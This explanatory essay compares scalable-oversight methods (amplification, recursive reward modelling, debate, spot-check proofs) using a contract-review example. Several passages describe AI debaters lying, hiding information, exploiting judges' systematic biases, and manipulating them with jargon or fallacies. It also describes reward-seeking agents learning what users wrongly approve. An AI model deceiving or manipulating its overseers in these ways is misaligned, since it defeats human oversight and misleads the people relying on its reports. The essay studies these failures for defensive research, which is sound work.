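In one step of amplification, the lawyer asks the model X how many clauses are fair in each half of the contract and adds the two answers, so the lawyer makes only one judgement. This saves work only because of what X has already learned. If people had to answer every subquestion, halving the contract until single clauses remained would take 1,024 readings and 1,023 additions, about twice the work of reading it.

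In recursive reward modelling, an assistant might report on the whole contract and mark ten doubtful clauses. The lawyer judges each of those ten and then gives a verdict, for a total of 11 judgements.

Debate can narrow the dispute to one clause, using a method that Irving and colleagues describe for counting the primes below some limit. Alice, who defends the figure of 700, says each half contains 350 fair clauses. The true numbers are 300 and 290, so Bob can challenge either half. Alice must then divide the half he picks. Whenever she overstates a total, she must overstate at least one of its two parts, so after ten halvings she is claiming that a single unfair clause is fair, and the lawyer needs to read only that clause.

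For spot-checks, a prover commits to a verdict on every clause. To reach 700, it has to give false verdicts on 110 clauses (10.7%). Checking 44 clauses at random will expose at least one of these more than 99% of the time.

Now change the rule, so that a single unfair clause spoils the contract, and suppose there is exactly one.

| Method | Human judgements | Exposes the false count of 700 if | Exposes the single bad clause if |
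|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 1,024 | The lawyer judges most clauses correctly | The lawyer judges that clause correctly |
| One amplification step | 1 | X counts both halves fairly accurately | X notices the clause among 512 |
| Assisted evaluation | 11 | The assistant's report is accurate | The assistant marks the clause |
| Debate over ten halvings | 1 | Bob knows which totals are too high and objects | Bob finds the clause and objects |
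| Spot-checks | 44 | The prover cannot change its answers later | The sample happens to include the clause, a 4.3% chance |

Spot-checking loses its guarantee. To have a 99% chance of finding the bad clause, the lawyer would have to read 1,014 of the 1,024.

Debate still needs only one judgement, but its result now depends entirely on Bob. If neither debater can tell which clause is bad, the protocols that withstand obfuscated arguments don't reduce the number of human answers needed. A claim that two halves are both free of bad clauses is twice as sensitive to error as a claim about one of them, so ten halvings give a sensitivity of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Li and colleagues proved that, in such cases, any protocol needs on the order of that many human answers.

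Amplification offers no guarantee to begin with, but it also has trouble learning rare faults. Suppose an average of one clause in 1,024 is unfair in the training contracts, and X has learned to label everything fair. X is right about 99.9% of single clauses. For longer passages, the lawyer checks each half with X, gets "fair" for both, and records "fair" as the correct answer. X's answers therefore match nearly all of its training labels, even though about 63% of whole contracts contain an unfair clause. Designers could avoid this by training X on many more unfair clauses than occur naturally, but only if they already know what unfair clauses look like.

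Ten halvings may also be too many for current models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, says that models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines.

### Who asks and who answers

The methods differ in five premises:

| | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Debate | Single-prover proof |
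|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subquestions | The overseer, or a model that imitates the overseer | The user, perhaps with help from agents | The opposing debater | The verifier, partly at random |
| Who answers them | Separate copies of X | Assistants trained to help with judging | A debater defending its claim | A prover that cannot adapt its answers |
| What the method assumes about the helper | X is honest and accurate enough in every round | Each assistant is honest and accurate enough | One debater defends the truth and is about as able as its opponent | Nothing about its honesty |
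| Basis of the guarantee | Hoped-for induction | Hoped-for induction | Theorems about ideal or stable debates | Theorems about robust computations |
| What defines the task | How the overseer divides it | How the user evaluates the result | The judge's instructions, or a computation written out beforehand | A computation written out beforehand |

The choice of subquestions matters most when there are too many to ask. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob replies with Bali. If a person can compare any two places, Alice can win only by starting with the best one, because Bob would otherwise name a better one. Even with 1,024 destinations, the debate needs only one comparison, while an amplification tree that compares two places at a time needs ten levels to find the best.

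In debate, one model learns by competing against another, so it can find objections that no person would have thought of. In amplification, the model that asks subquestions learns by imitating people, so if people don't know which question would expose an error, the model won't learn to ask it.

Christiano and colleagues think the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate is where the answers come from. In amplification, an independent copy of the model X answers each subquestion, while in debate the answers come from a debater that has learned to defend a particular answer to the main question. If the subquestion is whether a contract's termination clause is fair, a copy of X that sees only the clause has no position on the contract to defend, but a debater will look for whatever reading helps its case.

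Copies of X are independent only in that none sees the others' questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than the work of different people. It adds that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

Irving and colleagues argue that amplification and debate make similar assumptions about people. Debate requires that lying to a human judge is harder than refuting a lie. Amplification requires that lying is harder than questioning a lie when the human also asks the questions. But the two methods make different assumptions about AI. Amplification fails if the AI answering the human's questions is dishonest, whereas debate can tolerate a dishonest debater if the other debater opposes it.

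In an online discussion, Irving says that debate also needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows. If both are copies of one model and Bob can inspect Alice's context or reasoning, she should not be able to hide much from him. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot answer. A single-prover proof has no such requirement, because no second model has to argue against the prover.

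### What a theorem leaves open

A theorem helps only if its premises hold. The theorem for spot-checks requires the company to know beforehand that the number of fair clauses is not close to 700. The corresponding premise for amplification is that each round passes on only a limited amount of error. Researchers can state the first premise exactly and test it on particular tasks, but nobody has stated the second precisely enough to prove much from it.

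The theorems of Chen and colleagues also need a precisely specified task, which here includes the rule that 700 fair clauses are enough. Amplification needs no such rule, because the lawyer can decide while combining the answers that one harsh termination clause outweighs ten generous ones, and X learns this from the lawyer's decisions. Amplification therefore suits tasks that nobody can specify, but if the lawyer leaves something out, other people have no written rule in which to notice the omission.

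The 2018 version of debate leaves the criterion to the judge, while the later theorems about debate require a fixed rule for deciding each claim from its subclaims.

### Two questions about one huge computation

Irving suggests viewing amplification and debate as two faster ways to evaluate an enormous computation. In principle, people could carry out the full computation by following every branch of an argument, but this would take an exponential amount of work. For the contract, it would take 1,024 readings and 1,023 additions. Amplification saves work because X learns the answers to whole branches, and debate saves work because the judge follows only one branch.

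Irving then divides safety into two questions:

1. Is the full computation safe even if someone perturbs it slightly?
2. Does training produce the result of one of these slightly perturbed computations?

The first question would matter even if people could do all the work. It sets a weaker requirement than robustness, because the output may change as long as it stays safe. For example, slightly perturbing an evaluation of two transit plans might change which plan is chosen without doing any harm.

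For amplification, the full computation is HCH, an endless tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Hubinger asks whether that tree is aligned and, separately, whether a trained model pursues the goal of imitating it. These questions closely match Irving's two.

The same tree of human judgements may underlie both amplification and debate, so they can share an answer to the first question. They differ on the second, because amplification depends on every round of imitation staying close to the tree, while debate depends on competition between two agents settling into honest play. Irving and colleagues describe how debate might fail: both agents learn to be honest, then gradually lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then returns to lying and wins for a while.

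A single-prover proof does not solve the second problem either. But as long as the theorem's premises hold, a badly trained prover fails to produce a useful answer and seldom causes a wrong decision.

### Biases that people share

Systematic human bias can defeat both families by making the full computation unsafe. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the aim of scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. If people consistently misjudge the easier problems too, no method of reduction will help.

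If a lawyer tends to approve unfair clauses written in friendly, simple language, a model trained by amplification learns to approve them from the lawyer's answers. In recursive reward modelling, the reward model learns the same preference. A debater can lead the lawyer to the unfair clause and still lose because the lawyer approves it. A spot-check fails a prover that reports the clause as unfair and passes one that predicts the lawyer's mistake.

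The damage also depends on who chooses the questions. If the lawyer misjudges 1% of clauses, a model that imitates the lawyer will get roughly ten of the 1,024 wrong, which rarely matters when the contract needs 700 fair ones. A random check will also reach a misjudged clause only about one time in a hundred. But a debater who knows which clauses the lawyer misjudges can try to make every dispute end on one of them. Recursive reward modelling carries a similar danger, because the agent gets more reward by finding whatever the user wrongly approves.

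The way debaters present their arguments can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate between two AI models about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most versions, one side tried to manipulate readers with jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or by exploiting their tendency to give too much weight to what they read first. This was sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent person.

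Manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles were similar, from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Two features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than arbitrary attempts at manipulation would produce in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and training would select for persuasive tricks much more strongly than a single round of screening did.

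Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that if Alice begins with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that changes the judge's mind. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and identifying questions that people cannot judge reliably. A vote would not remove a bias that most judges share.

Irving is particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety method will work. This bias could affect every judgement about whether the method is ready.

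### Allowing for a few wrong judgements

The UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may therefore overrule up to that fraction of the human answers, and the other, Alice, must still win. If both have unlimited computing power, she can win only if her argument still holds with that many errors.

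If ε is 5% in the contract example, Bob can overrule 51 of the 1,024 verdicts. If the lawyer would call 760 clauses fair, Bob can reduce the number to 709, and the contract still passes. If the lawyer would call 740 fair, Bob can reduce it to 689, and the contract fails. The company rejects some acceptable contracts to protect itself against mistakes it cannot locate.

It is hard to choose which questions to measure the 5% over. If they include every clause lawyers see in their work, the 1,024 clauses in this contract are a tiny share, and Bob could overrule all of them. If they include only the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, the limit is more meaningful, but these may be strange questions that people get wrong much more than 5% of the time.

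Bob also has to choose which answers to overrule before he sees how the debate develops, and a complete list would be far too long. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, asking it about each answer, and resetting it after each question. Asking the copy a sample of questions would show whether it overrules too many answers.

In the discussion under the post, someone asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the correct answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts could spend more time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The second approach limits protection to what still allows useful work, so it may provide less than the developers need.

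### How far each method could reach

The boundary between the families is less clear in complexity theory. Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE can be defined either as the set of problems solvable by a polynomial-length game between two opponents, which matches debate, or as the set solvable by a polynomial-depth recursion, which matches amplification. They therefore expect the two methods to have similar power in theory.

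Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended the comparison to other methods. He assumed a human who can solve any problem in P and a model that performs optimally in training. A method accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a strategy that leads every optimal model to the right answers. In a second post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he raised several of his results:

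| Method | Class it can access |
|---|---|
| Imitating a person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification and recursive reward modelling | EXP, the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification with messages that point to texts of any length | R, every yes-or-no question that some algorithm is certain to settle |

These are lower bounds, so a method might be able to do more.

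The proof for amplification uses a long computer program. Suppose a person wants to know the program's state after a billion steps. The person asks the model for the state one step earlier and for the few memory cells that matter, then works out the last step. The model's answer about that earlier step must agree with its answer about the step before, and so on back to the starting state, which the person knows. An optimal model therefore answers correctly about all billion steps, even though the person works out only one step at a time.

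This recursion can be exponentially deep, while Irving and colleagues considered only polynomial depth. The extra depth expands the class of problems amplification can solve from PSPACE to EXP, but a real training process could not use that depth. If each round of training extended the model's knowledge by one step, the example would require about a billion rounds.

One commenter on Hubinger's first post objected to relying on optimal models at all. The commenter argued that if physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, they cannot behave as these models do, so safety arguments about optimal behaviour do not apply to them. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a method would do at its best, but warned against treating complexity classes as measures of human ability. A person can solve a small puzzle from a class that contains very hard problems, but cannot multiply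 a trillion numbers, even though that problem is easy in theory. The ranking in the table is therefore poor evidence that amplification would handle harder contracts than debate.

### Methods in between

Some forms of recursive reward modelling are close to debate. For example, if an agent proposes a network design and an assistant earns a reward for breaking it, the two are opponents in a short debate. Irving and colleagues extend this idea to reach debate. One model criticises an answer, another criticises those criticisms, and the exchange continues until a person can judge it.

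The two methods differ in how they reward the critic. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people rated highly, as in recursive reward modelling. Kenton and colleagues gave their critic a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, as in debate. The first kind of critic may learn to please its user, while the second may learn to attack sound work.

Irving and colleagues suggest adding an opponent to amplification by training the model that asks subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers it receives, instead of training it to imitate people. Amplification would then no longer depend on people to think of the right questions. Debate could also borrow from amplification by having debaters learn partly from statements that people have written.

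Cross-examination and the rewinding method of Guan and colleagues give interactive proofs something like amplification's separate copies, because no answer can depend on the other questions. However, a rewound prover still has access to the claim it is defending, while a copy of X in amplification may be given only one clause.

*Synthesizing amplification and debate*, another of Hubinger's 2020 posts, combines the two methods. Each side in the debate is an amplified system, a person assisted by the current model. After every argument, an amplified system also decides whether the answer is good enough or the debate should continue. The model learns to imitate the amplified system and also earns a reward when its side wins. The method becomes ordinary amplification if every debate stops after the first argument, and it gets closer to pure debate the longer the debates continue.

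A reader objected that debate's usual argument for honesty might not apply when a person stands between the model and the reward. Suppose a model advises someone playing rock, paper, scissors who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The person should play each move equally often, but to achieve this the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. Its best advice therefore differs from what the person should do. Similarly, a model that knows its human partner's biases might win debates by distorting what it tells them. Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the method to end up as amplification, so he was less worried about preserving debate's equilibrium exactly.

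### When to prefer each family

The case for amplification and recursive reward modelling is strongest when nobody can write down what a good answer is. Choosing between two contracts may mean weighing a lower price against a harsher termination clause and a supplier's reputation. An overseer who sees reports on all three can weigh them together. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are awkward for debate because it follows a single line of argument. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the considerations add up, as when counting fair clauses, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general.

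Amplification by imitation also has the advantage of not rewarding a model for winning arguments. If developers have good reason to trust the current model and can keep checking it, they may prefer using one model to inform the overseer over using two that are rewarded for persuading the overseer.

Interactive proofs are better when developers have no such reason to trust the assistant. In a debate, an opponent gains by finding the clause that a dishonest assistant would leave out. A single-prover proof about a robust computation does not depend on the prover's motives.

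Debate seems the best choice for the contract that one bad clause can spoil. The clause may be hard to find, but once Bob has pointed it out, the lawyer can judge it in minutes. Debate would be much less suitable if the harm came from how hundreds of clauses work together, because the lawyer could read any one of them and find nothing wrong.
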